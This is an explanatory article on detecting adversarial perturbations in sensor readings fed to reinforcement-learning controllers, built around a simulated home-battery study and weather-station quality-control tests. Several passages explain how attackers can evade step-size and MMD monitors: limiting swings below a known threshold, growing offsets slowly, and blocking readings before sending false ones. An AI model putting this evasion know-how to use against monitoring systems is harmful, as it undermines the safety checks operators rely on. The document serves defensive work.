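# Detecting adversarial perturbations in sensor data from changes over time

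## What it means for readings to look normal one at a time but not in sequence

Many automatic systems act on a stream of sensor readings. A home battery controller uses the outdoor temperature, electricity price and household demand to decide every hour whether to charge or discharge. A self-driving car does something similar with its cameras and range sensors many times a second. Anyone who can alter the readings can influence these decisions without touching the software. The usual safeguard is a range check, which rejects values that are physically impossible or unusual for the season, but it misses false values chosen from within the normal range. To look for these, engineers compare each reading with the ones before and after it and check for sequences that the real system would not produce.

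### Observations, perturbations and budgets

An observation is everything a model receives at one time step, and a feature is one component of it, such as outdoor temperature. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes an attack on a simulated battery controller whose observation has 31 features, including humidity, sunlight, the battery's charge, and forecasts of the weather and the electricity price 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Much of the research on falsified observations concerns such controllers, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists falsifying observations among the most studied attacks on them.

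An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to make the model err or act badly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), adds in its taxonomy of attacks that the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance. In symbols, if x(t) is the true value of a feature at time t and p(t) the perturbation, the model receives

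x′(t) = x(t) + p(t), with |p(t)| ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the most the attacker may change the feature at one time step. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) states the same limit for a whole observation, as a maximum distance between the false observation and the true one. Budgets can differ between features, and a feature the attacker cannot reach has a budget of zero.

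The perturbation changes the controller's reading but not the actual state of the system. The controller acts on the false reading, and the real battery charges or discharges accordingly. One step later, the true observation includes the effects of that action, whatever the attacker reports.

### Six temperatures

In an invented example, a weather sensor stands on flat inland country on a clear, calm day in May, when anything from 8 to 24 °C would be normal. The attacker can shift readings by up to 6 °C, which is far more than a careful attacker would use but makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

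| Hour | True value (°C) | Perturbation | Reported value (°C) | Change since last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 11 | +6 | 17 | – |
| 10:00 | 13 | −2 | 11 | −6 |
| 11:00 | 15 | +5 | 20 | +9 |
| 12:00 | 17 | −4 | 13 | −7 |
| 13:00 | 19 | 0 | 19 | +6 |
| 14:00 | 20 | −5 | 15 | −4 |

Each reported value is marginally plausible, meaning that it is normal when judged alone. The six reported values are the true ones in a different order, so their average, extremes and spread are identical, and no statistic that ignores order can distinguish the two columns. But the true temperature changes by an average of 1.8 °C an hour, and the reported one by 6.4 °C. Under a clear, calm sky, the air over a plain does not warm by nine degrees in one hour, cool by seven in the next and warm by six in the one after.

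The 13:00 reading is true, but it differs from the previous reading by six degrees because the previous reading was false. A large jump is evidence that one of the two readings is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Weather services built this distinction into their quality control long before attacks on machine-learning models became a concern. In *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization, Zahumenský (2004) suggested accepting air temperatures from −80 to +60 °C but marking as doubtful any one-minute value more than 3 °C from the one before. MADIS's *Meteorological Surface Quality Control Checks*, the rules of an American government service that collects station data, also separates limits on single values from limits on their rate of change. Broda-Milian and colleagues applied the idea to attacks,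 where a false observation has to be plausible both by itself and given the previous one.

### Why attacks tend to leave this trace

The commonest attacks on neural networks are gradient-based. The attacker takes the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse from its owner's point of view, and computes how it responds to a small change in each feature. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, then moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

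p(t) = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)).

Stronger versions take many smaller steps and cut the total back to the budget whenever it goes over. In either case, the calculation uses the observation at time t but not the previous perturbation, p(t−1).

The perturbation p can jump from +ε at one step to −ε at the next, making the reported change differ from the true change by 2ε. An attacker often has a reason to make it jump. To reverse the battery controller's decisions, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did, the attacker needs to push its output down when it was about to charge and up when it was about to discharge. The useful direction for perturbing the temperature feature can therefore flip when the decision does. Liang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of an attacker who controls the wind and, under the usual rules, may make it blow hard to the southeast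 at one moment and to the northwest at the next.

Later work on attacks identifies much the same problem. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that gradient-based methods consider only the current time step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attacks often produce inputs that contradict what the controller has already observed. Most defences also treat each time step separately. According to Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *TCRL*, existing methods for hardening safety-constrained controllers mostly assume that perturbations are independent from one step to the next.

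The trace of a perturbation can be visible to the naked eye. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) compares a perturbed photograph with a perturbed time series. Both perturbations were small by the usual measures, but the photograph looked unchanged while the curve had noticeable artefacts. In the battery controller's data, Broda-Milian and colleagues found the trace with a statistical test on the differences between successive observations, after the observations themselves had passed.

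This pattern results from how current attack methods work, and an attacker can avoid it. If the gradient keeps the same sign for a whole day, the perturbation is a constant offset, and the changes between readings are exactly the true ones except when the offset begins and ends. An attacker can also deliberately limit p(t) − p(t−1), the change in the perturbation between readings, as Liang and colleagues did in their attacks, or increase a false offset so slowly that no single step stands out.

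### What the attacker can reach and know

A claim that a monitor detects attacks means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker here wants to make the controller perform badly over time without raising an alarm. What the attacker knows and can do varies between installations.

Attackers can alter readings in several ways. Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that Modbus and DNP3, two protocols widely used in energy equipment, allow someone on the local network to intercept measurements and change them in transit. An attacker may also tamper with a sensor's firmware or physically reach a sensor in an unguarded place. Attackers can also leave the equipment alone and change what it measures. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, describes stickers that make a camera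 misread a road sign, laser pulses that imitate the echoes a range-finder detects, forged satellite-navigation signals, and sound waves that shake a gyroscope so that it registers motion that never happened.

How an attacker alters the readings matters to the defender. An attacker who rewrites numbers on a network link can set each value exactly, but one who aims a laser at a moving car has less control and must sustain the deception as distance, angle and light change. According to Zhang and colleagues, consistency checks exploit this difficulty, since many physical attacks lack either the precision or the continuity to keep successive readings in agreement. Physical attacks may thus look disjointed because they are hard to carry out, and digital ones because of how the attacker computed them. Better software would let the attacker fix the digital problem but not the physical one.

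NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model, from black-box attackers, who have little or none, with a range of gray-box cases between. White-box access is plausible, since a stolen backup or a bribed employee would provide it. Black-box attackers can still attack by recording what the controller observed and how it acted, training an imitation on those records, computing perturbations against the imitation, and using them on the real controller.

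For a monitor, whether the attacker knows the detector matters more than whether they know the controller. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and shapes the perturbation to avoid it. NIST treats this as a form of white-box attack, but an attacker may have a copy of the controller without knowing that anyone is watching the step sizes, or may know the alarm limits from a manual but nothing about the controller. A defender who publishes a detection rate should say which of these attackers it applies to. If the attacker knows that the limit is 5 °C an hour, a step-size check guarantees little more than that steps will stay below 5 °C.

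The attacker cannot change some inputs. Broda-Milian and colleagues give the controller's internal clock as an example, and in the attack they tuned for stealth they set the perturbation budget of every time feature to zero. A reliable clock is very useful to the defender because it fixes where in the daily cycle each reading should fall. The controller's log of its own actions, or a second sensor on separate wiring, may be equally safe. The monitor's stored past readings also have to be protected from the attacker, as does the data from which it learned what is normal. An attacker who could rewrite yesterday's values could make any change between readings look small. NIST classes tampering with training data as poisoning, a separate kind of attack that requires other defences.

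### Attacks, faults and rare events

A temporal check measures how unusual a sequence is. An attack is one possible cause of an unusual sequence, and in most installations it will be the least common.

Zahumenský lists several kinds of fault in sensor data: slow drift in a sensor's calibration, instruments that jam on one value, and gross errors from malfunction or processing mistakes. Some of these closely resemble the six temperatures in the table. Graybeal, Eggleston and DeGaetano (2002) examined historical hourly records in *A climatology of extreme hourly temperature variability across the United States*. Nearly all the flagged temperatures that they judged erroneous were spikes or dips, probably from mistakes in copying down the numbers.

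Abrupt changes can also occur without any sensor error. On the morning of 22 January 1943, the temperature in Spearfish, South Dakota, rose from −4 to 45 °F in two minutes, a rise of about 27 °C. According to the National Weather Service, it later fell by 58 °F (32 °C) in 27 minutes, and such swings occurred several times that morning as the boundary between warm and cold air moved back and forth across the Black Hills. All of those readings were correct, yet the first jump would have exceeded Zahumenský's one-minute limit several times over. This is why the invented sensor stands on a plain under a calm sky. Whether weather could produce a given change depends on the place and its conditions, so a limit copied from one site to another may be wrong.

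The three causes call for different responses. A broken sensor needs replacing. During a rare event, the controller needs to rely on its sensors, perhaps more urgently than usual. An attack means that other readings over the same link are also suspect, and that the attacker may respond to whatever the operator does next. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) and *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), which includes interviews with researchers and industry managers, both argue for telling faults from attacks for practical reasons like these. Telling them apart generally requires evidence from outside the suspect stream. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) place one detector beside the controller and another beside the physical plant. They separate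 faults from attacks by how each detector responds, which a monitor with only one stream of readings cannot do.

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean observations, or of clean periods, that raise an alarm. For a single feature read every hour, a rate of 1% produces about 88 false alarms a year, and Broda-Milian and colleagues warn that operators may ignore a detector that is often wrong. Wider limits lower the false-alarm rate but lengthen the detection delay, which is the time between the first falsified observation and the alarm. If the 09:00 value in the table is the first one the monitor receives, a limit of 5 °C raises an alarm at 10:00, while a limit of 8 °C raises one at 11:00, after the controller has acted on one more false reading.

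### Three kinds of check

Each check compares new data with a baseline, which is a record or model of clean behaviour. The checks differ in which part of that behaviour they use.

- A step-size check takes the absolute difference between a feature's value and its previous value, known as the inter-sample variation, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit.
- A periodicity check tests whether a feature follows its expected cycle, such as the daily rise and fall of temperature or the rhythm of a heartbeat.
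- A check on the agreement of predictions compares forecasts with one another and with the values that later arrive.

The last of these uses the residual, which is the observed value minus the value a model predicted. If a forecast made at dawn predicted 15 °C for 11:00, the reported 20 °C leaves a residual of +5 °C, which in this case is exactly what the attacker added.

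## Measuring normal change between readings and setting step-size limits

A step-size check needs a baseline of normal steps. The defender takes clean data, preferably a year or more of it, with the same sampling interval and units as the data the controller receives. For each feature, the defender then computes the inter-sample variation at every time step:

d(t) = |x(t) − x(t−1)|.

The absolute value of each change is necessary because rises and falls cancel. Signed changes over any period add up to the last value minus the first, so over a year their average is close to zero even if the readings jump wildly. Known faults should be removed from the data, but storms and other real extremes should stay in, because removing them will make the limits too tight.

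*The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the thesis behind the battery-controller study, reports these steps for a clean simulated year of hourly observations. Outdoor temperature changed by an average of 0.026 of its range per hour, or about 0.7 °C, and the largest change was about 0.29 of the range, or 7.6 °C. Electricity price had an even wider gap between its average step, 0.07 of its range, and its largest, 0.97. The average step is therefore little help in setting a limit, and the defender should keep the whole distribution of steps.

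In the same data, solar generation never rose above 0.004, although the simulator was supposed to rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Its average step of 0.00026 was 6.5% of the range it actually covered, about the same as for sunlight, but on the intended scale that step makes the signal look extremely smooth. Checking each feature's real range before comparing steps or budgets helps avoid this mistake.

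### Grouping steps by hour, season and operating mode

A single limit for the whole year has to allow for the most changeable hour in it. A tariff that switches between a cheap and an expensive rate at fixed times would produce price steps like those Broda-Milian measured: almost the full range at the switch and nothing in between. One limit for all hours would have to accept such a jump at any time, whereas separate limits for each hour would accept it only when the tariff changes. Similarly, passing clouds can change direct sunlight by hundreds of watts per square metre from one daytime reading to the next, but at night the normal step is zero. (Whether the readings follow the right daily curve is a separate question, which a periodicity check addresses.)

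For features that the controller affects, the normal change between readings depends on the operating mode. A battery's state of charge should rise quickly when the battery is charging at full power and hardly change when it is idle. If the controller's log of its own actions is safe from the attacker, the defender can use the log to choose the right limit for each step.

A year of hourly readings has 8,759 steps, but dividing them by hour of day and season leaves 96 groups of about 91 steps each, too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand step. One solution is to merge similar hours. Another is to divide each step by the typical step for its group, find a single high quantile of all the rescaled steps, and multiply it by each group's typical step to get that group's limit. Rescaling works if the groups differ mainly in typical step size, and less well if some hours have far more extreme outliers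 than others.

### Why differences can reveal what levels hide

A short calculation shows when it is better to look at the differences between readings than at the readings themselves, which statisticians call the levels. Let the clean signal have variance σ² and lag-one autocorrelation ρ, which is the correlation between each value and the one before it. For hourly temperature, ρ is close to 1. The variance of a clean step is

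Var[x(t) − x(t−1)] = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Now let the attacker add a perturbation with variance s² and lag-one autocorrelation r, uncorrelated with the signal. By the same calculation, its steps have variance 2s²(1 − r). Because the two are uncorrelated, their variances add. The perturbation therefore raises the variance of the levels by the fraction

s²/σ²

and the variance of the differences by the fraction

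s²(1 − r) / [σ²(1 − ρ)].

The second fraction is (1 − r)/(1 − ρ) times the first. If ρ = 0.98 and the perturbation is random from one step to the next, so that r = 0, the second fraction is 1/0.02 = 50 times the first.

For example, suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 6 °C and the attacker adds or subtracts 1.2 °C at random each hour. The variance of the levels rises from 36 to 37.44, or 4%, which is easy to mistake for a slightly unusual month. The variance of the hourly steps rises from 1.44 to 4.32, or 200%.

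The gain depends heavily on r. A perturbation that reverses at every step has r = −1 and doubles the gain to a hundredfold. The gain shrinks as the perturbation becomes smoother and disappears when r reaches ρ. A perturbation that changes more slowly than the temperature is harder to see in the differences than in the levels.

The calculation also assumes that the perturbation is unrelated to the signal, which may not be true of an attack computed from the observation. If the two are related, the variance of the reported steps also includes twice the covariance between the true step and the change in the perturbation. An attacker who subtracts a little when the temperature rises and adds a little when it falls makes this covariance negative, which can make the reported steps smaller than the true ones.

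Tripling the variance of the differences between readings would be obvious over a month of data, but most individual differences would still look normal. A limit on single steps misses this change, so it helps to also test whole sets of differences, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares two sets of samples.

### Choosing the limit

The step-size limit can come from physics or from the data. A 10 kWh battery on a 5 kW charger cannot gain more than half its capacity in an hour, so a larger reported gain must be wrong. Physical limits like this cause almost no false alarms, but for features such as temperature they are usually too loose to help much.

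The alternative is to set the limit at a high quantile of the clean steps. At the 99.9th percentile, 0.1% of clean steps raise an alarm, or about nine a year for an hourly feature. A common shortcut is the mean plus three standard deviations, which would be above about 99.9% of step sizes if they followed a bell curve, but they generally have a long upper tail. CMAR, a Canadian marine monitoring programme, uses both methods. In its *QC Tests & Thresholds*, the limits on single values are the historical mean plus or minus three standard deviations. For sudden temperature spikes, which have a skewed distribution, its *temp thresholds* compares the 90th, 95th and 99.7th percentiles and adopts the highest to avoid false alarms. A second limit, for especially bad spikes, is three times as high.

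The attacker's budget determines how much a step-size limit can detect. Suppose the budget, ε, is 3% of a 40 °C temperature range, or 1.2 °C. Opposite perturbations to two consecutive readings can then change the step between them by up to 2ε, or 2.4 °C. In general, a reported step can exceed a limit L only if the true step is larger than L − 2ε. With a limit of 4 °C an hour, the attack can raise an alarm only when the true temperature changes by more than 1.6 °C in an hour and the perturbation pushes the step in the same direction.

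Broda-Milian's data have a narrower temperature range, so the same ε of 0.03 corresponds to 0.8 °C, and two opposite perturbations change a step by at most 1.6 °C. If the defender set the limit L at the largest clean step, 7.6 °C, the attack would trigger an alarm only when the true temperature changed by more than 6 °C in an hour, and the average hourly change is 0.7 °C. This limit would cause no false alarms on the baseline data but would almost never detect the attack. Separate limits for calm hours help because L can be lower when true steps are small.

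### False alarms from many features

False alarms add up quickly when the monitor watches many features. The battery controller's observation has 31. If they were independent and each exceeded its limit 0.1% of the time, the share of clean observations with at least one alarm would be

1 − 0.999³¹ ≈ 3.05%,

or about 267 hourly observations a year. That is five a week, from limits that each looked strict.

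The defender could bring the total back to 0.1% by dividing the allowance among the features, giving each one 0.0032%. But a step that rare occurs about once every three and a half years, so the defender cannot measure its size from a single year of data and would have to extrapolate the tail of the distribution or collect more data.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two or more features exceed their limits in the same hour. If 31 independent features each exceed their limits in 0.1% of normal hours, this would cause about four false alarms a year. This rule suits attacks that perturb many features at once, as gradient-based ones usually do, but it misses an attacker who can reach only one sensor.

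Real features are correlated. A cold front changes temperature, humidity and sunlight together, and the controller's observation also includes several forecasts of each. Shared causes make alarms coincide, so fewer hours contain an alarm than the 267 in the calculation, but more hours contain two. The defender should run the complete set of limits on clean data that was not used to set them, and count the alarms. A single bad reading also tends to produce two large steps, one away from the normal value and one back, which should count as one event.

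### Step and spike tests for weather and ocean data

WMO's *Guide to the Global Observing System* (2010) suggests the following limits for automatic weather stations. The step limits apply to successive one-minute values, and the last column gives the smallest amount each feature should vary in an hour.

| Feature | Step is doubtful above | Step is erroneous above | Minimum variation in 60 minutes |
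|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 3 °C | 10 °C | 0.1 °C |
| Relative humidity | 10 percentage points | 15 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Atmospheric pressure | 0.5 hPa | 2 hPa | 0.1 hPa |
| Wind speed | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Solar radiation | 800 W/m² | 1,000 W/m² | – |
| Soil temperature, 1 m deep | 0.1 °C | 0.2 °C | – |

The step limit for air temperature is thirty times the limit for deep soil temperature. A large step can be real, as at Spearfish, so WMO has stations mark readings that exceed the limit as doubtful and leave the decision to a data centre.

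For ocean data, U.S. IOOS (2020), the American ocean-observing programme, recommends similar tests in a manual from its quality-control project, QARTOD. Its spike test compares a reading with the average of its two neighbours:

|x(t−1) − [x(t−2) + x(t)]/2|.

A steady rise scores zero, however steep. In the manual's example, a score above 3 °C makes a reading suspect and a score above 8 °C makes it fail. The six invented temperatures, reported as 17, 11, 20, 13, 19 and 15 °C, give scores of 7.5, 8, 6.5 and 5 for the four middle readings, so all four are suspect, including the true one at 13:00. The unperturbed series never scores above 0.5. The test also can't score a reading until the next one arrives, and by then an hourly controller will have acted on the suspect reading.

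Zahumenský proposed a related test that adds a reading's distances from its two neighbours and compares the sum with four standard deviations of the feature, calculated over at least the previous ten minutes. A lone spike is far from both neighbours, so it fails more easily than the first reading of a lasting change, which is far only from the reading before it.

The QARTOD manual's rate-of-change test is much more lenient than it looks. In one example, a step is suspect if it exceeds three standard deviations of the temperature over the previous 25 hours, a period long enough to cover the daily and tidal cycles. This limit is based on the spread of the levels, σ, and by the formula above, the steps have a standard deviation of only 0.2σ when ρ = 0.98, so the limit is 15 times the typical spread of the steps. If air temperature swings smoothly between 8 and 20 °C over a day, its standard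 deviation is about 4.2 °C and the limit is nearly 13 °C an hour, so the nine-degree jump in the invented example would pass. The rule makes more sense in water where the temperature varies little over a day. For air temperature, a limit based on the steps themselves is far more sensitive.

### Adjusting for the sampling interval and missing readings

A step-size limit is valid only for the sampling interval it was set for. WMO's limit is 2 °C between raw samples taken 6 to 12 seconds apart and 3 °C between one-minute averages, so it grows more slowly than the interval. Multiplying the one-minute limit by 60 for hourly data would give a useless limit of 180 °C, but keeping it at 3 °C would flag many ordinary changes.

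The same problem arises when readings go missing, because the next step then spans a longer time. For a gap of k intervals, the standard deviation of the change is

σ√[2(1 − ρₖ)],

where ρₖ is the correlation between values k intervals apart. If ρ₁ = 0.98 and ρ₂ = 0.98², a two-hour change is typically 1.4 times as large as a one-hour change. But during steady morning warming, it is twice as large: the true temperature in the invented example rises 2 °C in one hour and 4 °C in two. It is safer to measure |x(t) − x(t−k)| directly on clean data for each gap length that is likely to occur, and to set a separate limit for each.

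Software often fills a gap by repeating the last value. This creates a series of zero-size steps followed by one too large for the normal limit, so the monitor should use the original readings and the actual time between them. Wider limits after a gap also give an attacker a reason to block readings before sending a false one, so missing data should raise its own alarm. The U.S. IOOS gap test does this by failing data that don't arrive within the expected time.

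### Lower limits for frozen signals

A sensor stuck on one value has a step size of zero, so it passes every upper limit. An attacker can pass the same way by repeating a reading that suits the attack. The monitor therefore also needs a lower limit on variation.

The QARTOD manual has two such tests. In its example of the flat-line test, a reading is suspect if it matches the previous two or three to within 0.05°, and fails if the run of matching readings is about two longer. (The manual's description and sample code count the run slightly differently.) The attenuated-signal test covers a sensor whose readings still change, but too little, for example because debris has wrapped around it. In the manual's example, the data are suspect if the temperature varies by less than 0.5 °C in 12 hours, and fail if it varies by less than 0.1 °C.

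Some features can legitimately stay constant. The WMO sets no minimum change for soil temperature, and it exempts humidity above 95% and ground temperature near freezing, where melting snow can hold it constant. For the battery controller, the exceptions would include sunlight at night and the electricity price between tariff changes.

These minimums are low because a broken sensor usually produces almost no variation. An attacker can defeat the flat-line test by adding a tenth of a degree of random noise to a frozen value. A minimum taken from the baseline for the same hours and season is harder to meet. If the temperature rose by at least 3 °C between 09:00 and 14:00 on 99% of clean May days, a rise of half a degree should trigger an alarm. The baseline has to include overcast days, when the temperature may hardly change.

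### What changes when the cause is an attacker

The people who designed these tests had faults in mind, and some of their choices are unsafe against an attacker.

WMO places the basic checks at the weather station, which sends the results along with the data. This works for a broken thermometer, but an attacker on the network can alter a reading after the station has checked it and leave the "good" flag in place. The monitor therefore has to run the checks again where the controller receives the data.

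U.S. IOOS requires operators to publish their thresholds so that users can judge the data, but attackers can read them too. Keeping the thresholds secret would help only a little, since anyone who has recorded clean readings for long enough can estimate the largest normal change between readings.

Limits that update automatically are a more serious weakness. In the earlier example, random perturbations of 1.2 °C tripled the variance of the steps. If the defender sets the limit at three standard deviations and recalculates it from recent steps, the attack raises it from 3.6 to 6.2 °C, and the attacker's larger steps count as normal. The baseline should stay fixed until someone has reviewed the new data.

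The defender also has to decide which reading to use for comparison after an alarm. For raw samples, WMO's rule is to leave the suspect value out of the average but still compare the next value with it, so that a burst of noise removes only one or two samples. If an attacker adds a constant offset, this rule produces one alarm at the start and then accepts every false reading that follows. Comparing new readings with the last trusted one would keep the alarm active, but it would also do so when a real cold front caused the change.

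Another sensor can show whether a sudden step is real. The QARTOD manual describes a test that flags a temperature step if a nearby sensor shows no similar change, but notes that few sensors have a close enough neighbour. NORDKLIM, a project of the Nordic weather services, found that comparisons between stations were mainly useful after the fact, because they need data from enough stations. A controller could check a reading more quickly against a second thermometer on separate wiring.

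An adaptive attacker often needs only a small adjustment to stay within the limit. If the true temperature rises by 2 °C in an hour and the attacker switches the false offset from −1.2 to +1.2 °C, the reported step is 4.4 °C. With a limit of 4 °C, the attacker can avoid detection by reducing the swing from 2.4 to 2 °C. Switching the other way gives a reported step of −0.4 °C and needs no adjustment. A limit of 3 °C would cut the upward swing to 1 °C, but it would also flag every hour in which the true temperature changed by more than 3 °C. It would still not stop a false offset that grows in smaller steps.

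## An experiment on a battery controller fed falsified readings

The step limits in the weather and ocean manuals come from experience with faulty instruments. Learning what a deliberate attack looks like in the data requires carrying one out, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did in a simulated house with a battery. When they tested the falsified readings, the raw values passed, but the differences from one hour to the next failed.

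### The house, the controller and the attack

The simulator, CityLearn, replays recorded data from a Californian study of homes with solar panels and calculates how the battery responds to the controller. Each run covers a year in hourly steps. The recorded data matter because artificially generated weather might change too smoothly or too roughly between steps, making a detector look better or worse than it is. Of the controller's 31 features, 6 encode the time, 17 describe the weather and the grid's carbon emissions (forecasts included), and 8 concern the building.

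CityLearn scores a controller by dividing the electricity the home draws from the grid by what it would draw without a battery, so a score below 1 is a saving. One controller, which chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging, scored 0.88. Another, which could choose any level, did about as well, and the main attack targeted that one. The attacker knew the controller's internal parameters and could falsify its readings every hour of the year, within these limits:

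- Most features could move by at most ε = 0.03 of their range, which is 0.8 °C for temperature, 2.7 percentage points for humidity, 3 percentage points for the battery's charge and 1 cent per kWh for the electricity price.
- The clock features and solar generation had a budget of zero.
- Net electricity consumption, which CityLearn scales incorrectly, had a much smaller budget to match its real range.
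- No value could leave the range from 0 to 1.

The last limit cut the damage by more than a third, but without it some sunlight readings would have been negative.

The attack raised the score by 0.085, from about 0.88 without the attack, so the home used nearly 10% more electricity. It still used less than it would have without a battery, but it lost about 70% of the saving.

A far more damaging attack, on the controller with fixed levels, raised the score to 3.27. According to Broda-Milian, however, the most heavily altered feature in each observation moved by an average of 29% of its range, which would be obvious to anyone looking at the data. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid*, a 2025 conference paper, similarly found that large sensor falsifications did severe harm but were easier for operators to detect.

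### How MMD compares two sets of readings

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is built on a measure of similarity between two data points, called a kernel. The study used the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the points and h controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical points score 1 and distant ones score close to 0. MMD combines three averages:

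MMD² = (average k within set 1) + (average k within set 2) − 2 × (average k between the sets).

If both sets come from the same distribution, a point is about as similar to the points in the other set as to those in its own, so the terms nearly cancel.

In the example of six invented temperatures, the true and reported columns contain the same six numbers, so their MMD is exactly zero. The true step sizes are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 °C, and the reported ones are 6, 9, 7, 6 and 4 °C. With h = 3 °C, the average similarity is 0.98 within the true steps, 0.79 within the reported steps and 0.36 between the two sets. The MMD² for the steps is therefore 0.98 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.36 = 1.05, out of a maximum of 2.

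An MMD value is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on h, the number of points and how spread out they are. A permutation test shows whether the value is unusually large. As Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *USAD*, a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, the tester pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two new sets, and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one. There are 126 ways to split the example's ten steps into two groups of five, and only the real split reaches 1.05, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.8%.

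Broda-Milian and colleagues used 10,000 random resamplings to estimate the probability of getting an MMD at least this large if the two distributions were the same. They describe this, not quite correctly, as the probability that the distributions are the same.

Shuffling also treats hourly readings as independent of each other, which they are not. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) notes that this produces too many false positives on time series, and offers a different resampling method. But that method assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout, as *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) points out, and weather patterns change over a year.

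### Splitting a clean year into two fair halves

To interpret the MMD between clean and falsified data, the researchers needed to know how much two sets of clean data differ. CityLearn replays the same records and the trained controller responds to them in the same way, so a second run would have produced the same data. The researchers therefore had to split a single year of clean data into two sets.

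Most of the obvious ways to split the genuine readings into two sets with the same distribution failed. When the sets were consecutive months, weeks or days, the test often found different distributions, with p-values below 0.05, because winter differs from summer and weekends differ from weekdays. Putting even hours in one set and odd hours in the other failed too, because 14:00 is then always in one set and 15:00 in the other, so the clock features never match.

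The split that worked put 12 random hours from each day in one set and the other 12 in the second. Both sets then covered every day of the year equally, and no hour of the day was consistently in the same set. The researchers repeated the split 100 times to get a range of normal MMDs and p-values. An attack passed if its MMD was within or below the normal range and its p-value was within the normal range.

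A working monitor can't use this split, because it has to compare new data with older data. The failed splits show that comparing this week with last week would often raise an alarm on clean data. A week in May needs a baseline from the same season in earlier years, with the same mix of weekdays and hours. Even then, two clean Mays will differ more than two random halves of the same days, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than the one in the experiment.

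### Why the readings passed and the steps failed

The thesis reports these comparisons with clean data for attacks on the controller that could choose any level:

| Data | Limits on the attack | MMD | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | ε = 0.05, all features open to attack | 0.00054 | 0.001% |
| Observations | ε = 0.05, clock protected | 0.00038 | 0.47% |
| Observations | ε = 0.03, clock protected | 0.00017 | 100% |
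| Observations | All the limits listed earlier | 0.00023 | 39% |
| Inter-sample variations | All the limits listed earlier | 0.0035 | 0% |

The MMD between the fully constrained attack's observations and the clean ones was lower than the MMD for any of the 100 clean pairs. This is because each false observation is a slightly altered copy of a clean one, so the comparison lacks most of the chance differences between two random halves of a year.

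The inter-sample variations of the same readings had a reported probability of 0%, meaning that essentially none of the 10,000 resamplings gave such a large MMD. The attack increased the average hourly step by 49% for temperature, 50% for net electricity consumption, 20% for humidity and price, and 9% for sunlight. Some of the increase in net consumption was real, because the falsified readings changed how the controller used the battery. These increases are consistent with the earlier variance calculation.

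The 0% figure probably overstates the certainty, because shuffling makes false positives more likely and the study gives a clean baseline for the observations but not for the steps. But the study compared the same hours with and without the attack, so the attack very likely caused the 50% increase in the average temperature step.

The third row of the table shows a weakness of MMD. The attack in that row could alter solar generation by 0.03, although the feature's real values never exceeded 0.004. A false reading could therefore be more than seven times the highest real one, yet the test still gave a probability of 100%. This is because the kernel uses the total distance across all 31 features, and an error of 0.03 in one of them hardly changes that total. Passing an MMD test on whole observations doesn't mean that every feature is plausible, so the monitor should also check each feature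 separately.

### How many steps fell outside the clean range

Although the falsified steps had a different distribution from the clean steps, 97.6% of them were within the clean range. If the defender had set each limit at the largest clean step, the limits would have missed nearly all of the falsified readings. In the thesis's plots of the features with the highest variation, the distributions of clean and falsified step sizes have different shapes but overlap entirely.

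If the percentage refers to hours, the other 2.4% is about 210 hours a year, or one hour in every 42 if they were evenly spread. The limits would then detect an attack that continued for weeks, but could easily miss one that lasted an evening. The result also makes the limits look slightly better than they are, because they come from the same year as the test. A new clean year would probably contain a few steps larger than any in that one.

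The study also says that "only 15.3% have more than one outlying feature", but neither the paper nor the thesis says what this is a share of. It is probably a share of the 2.4% outside the clean range, which would be about 32 hours in the year. It can hardly be a share of all observations, because that would mean about 1,340 hours with at least two outlying features each, or some 2,700 outliers, and the features with the highest variation had fewer than ten outliers apiece. If it is a share of the 2.4%, a rule that waits for two features to exceed their limits in the same hour would have missed more than 99% of the attack.

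Broda-Milian suggests that machine learning might separate clean from falsified steps by using all the features together. That seems plausible, since a set of steps can be unusual in combination even if each step is normal, but the study did not test it.

### Detecting an attack from many hours or from one

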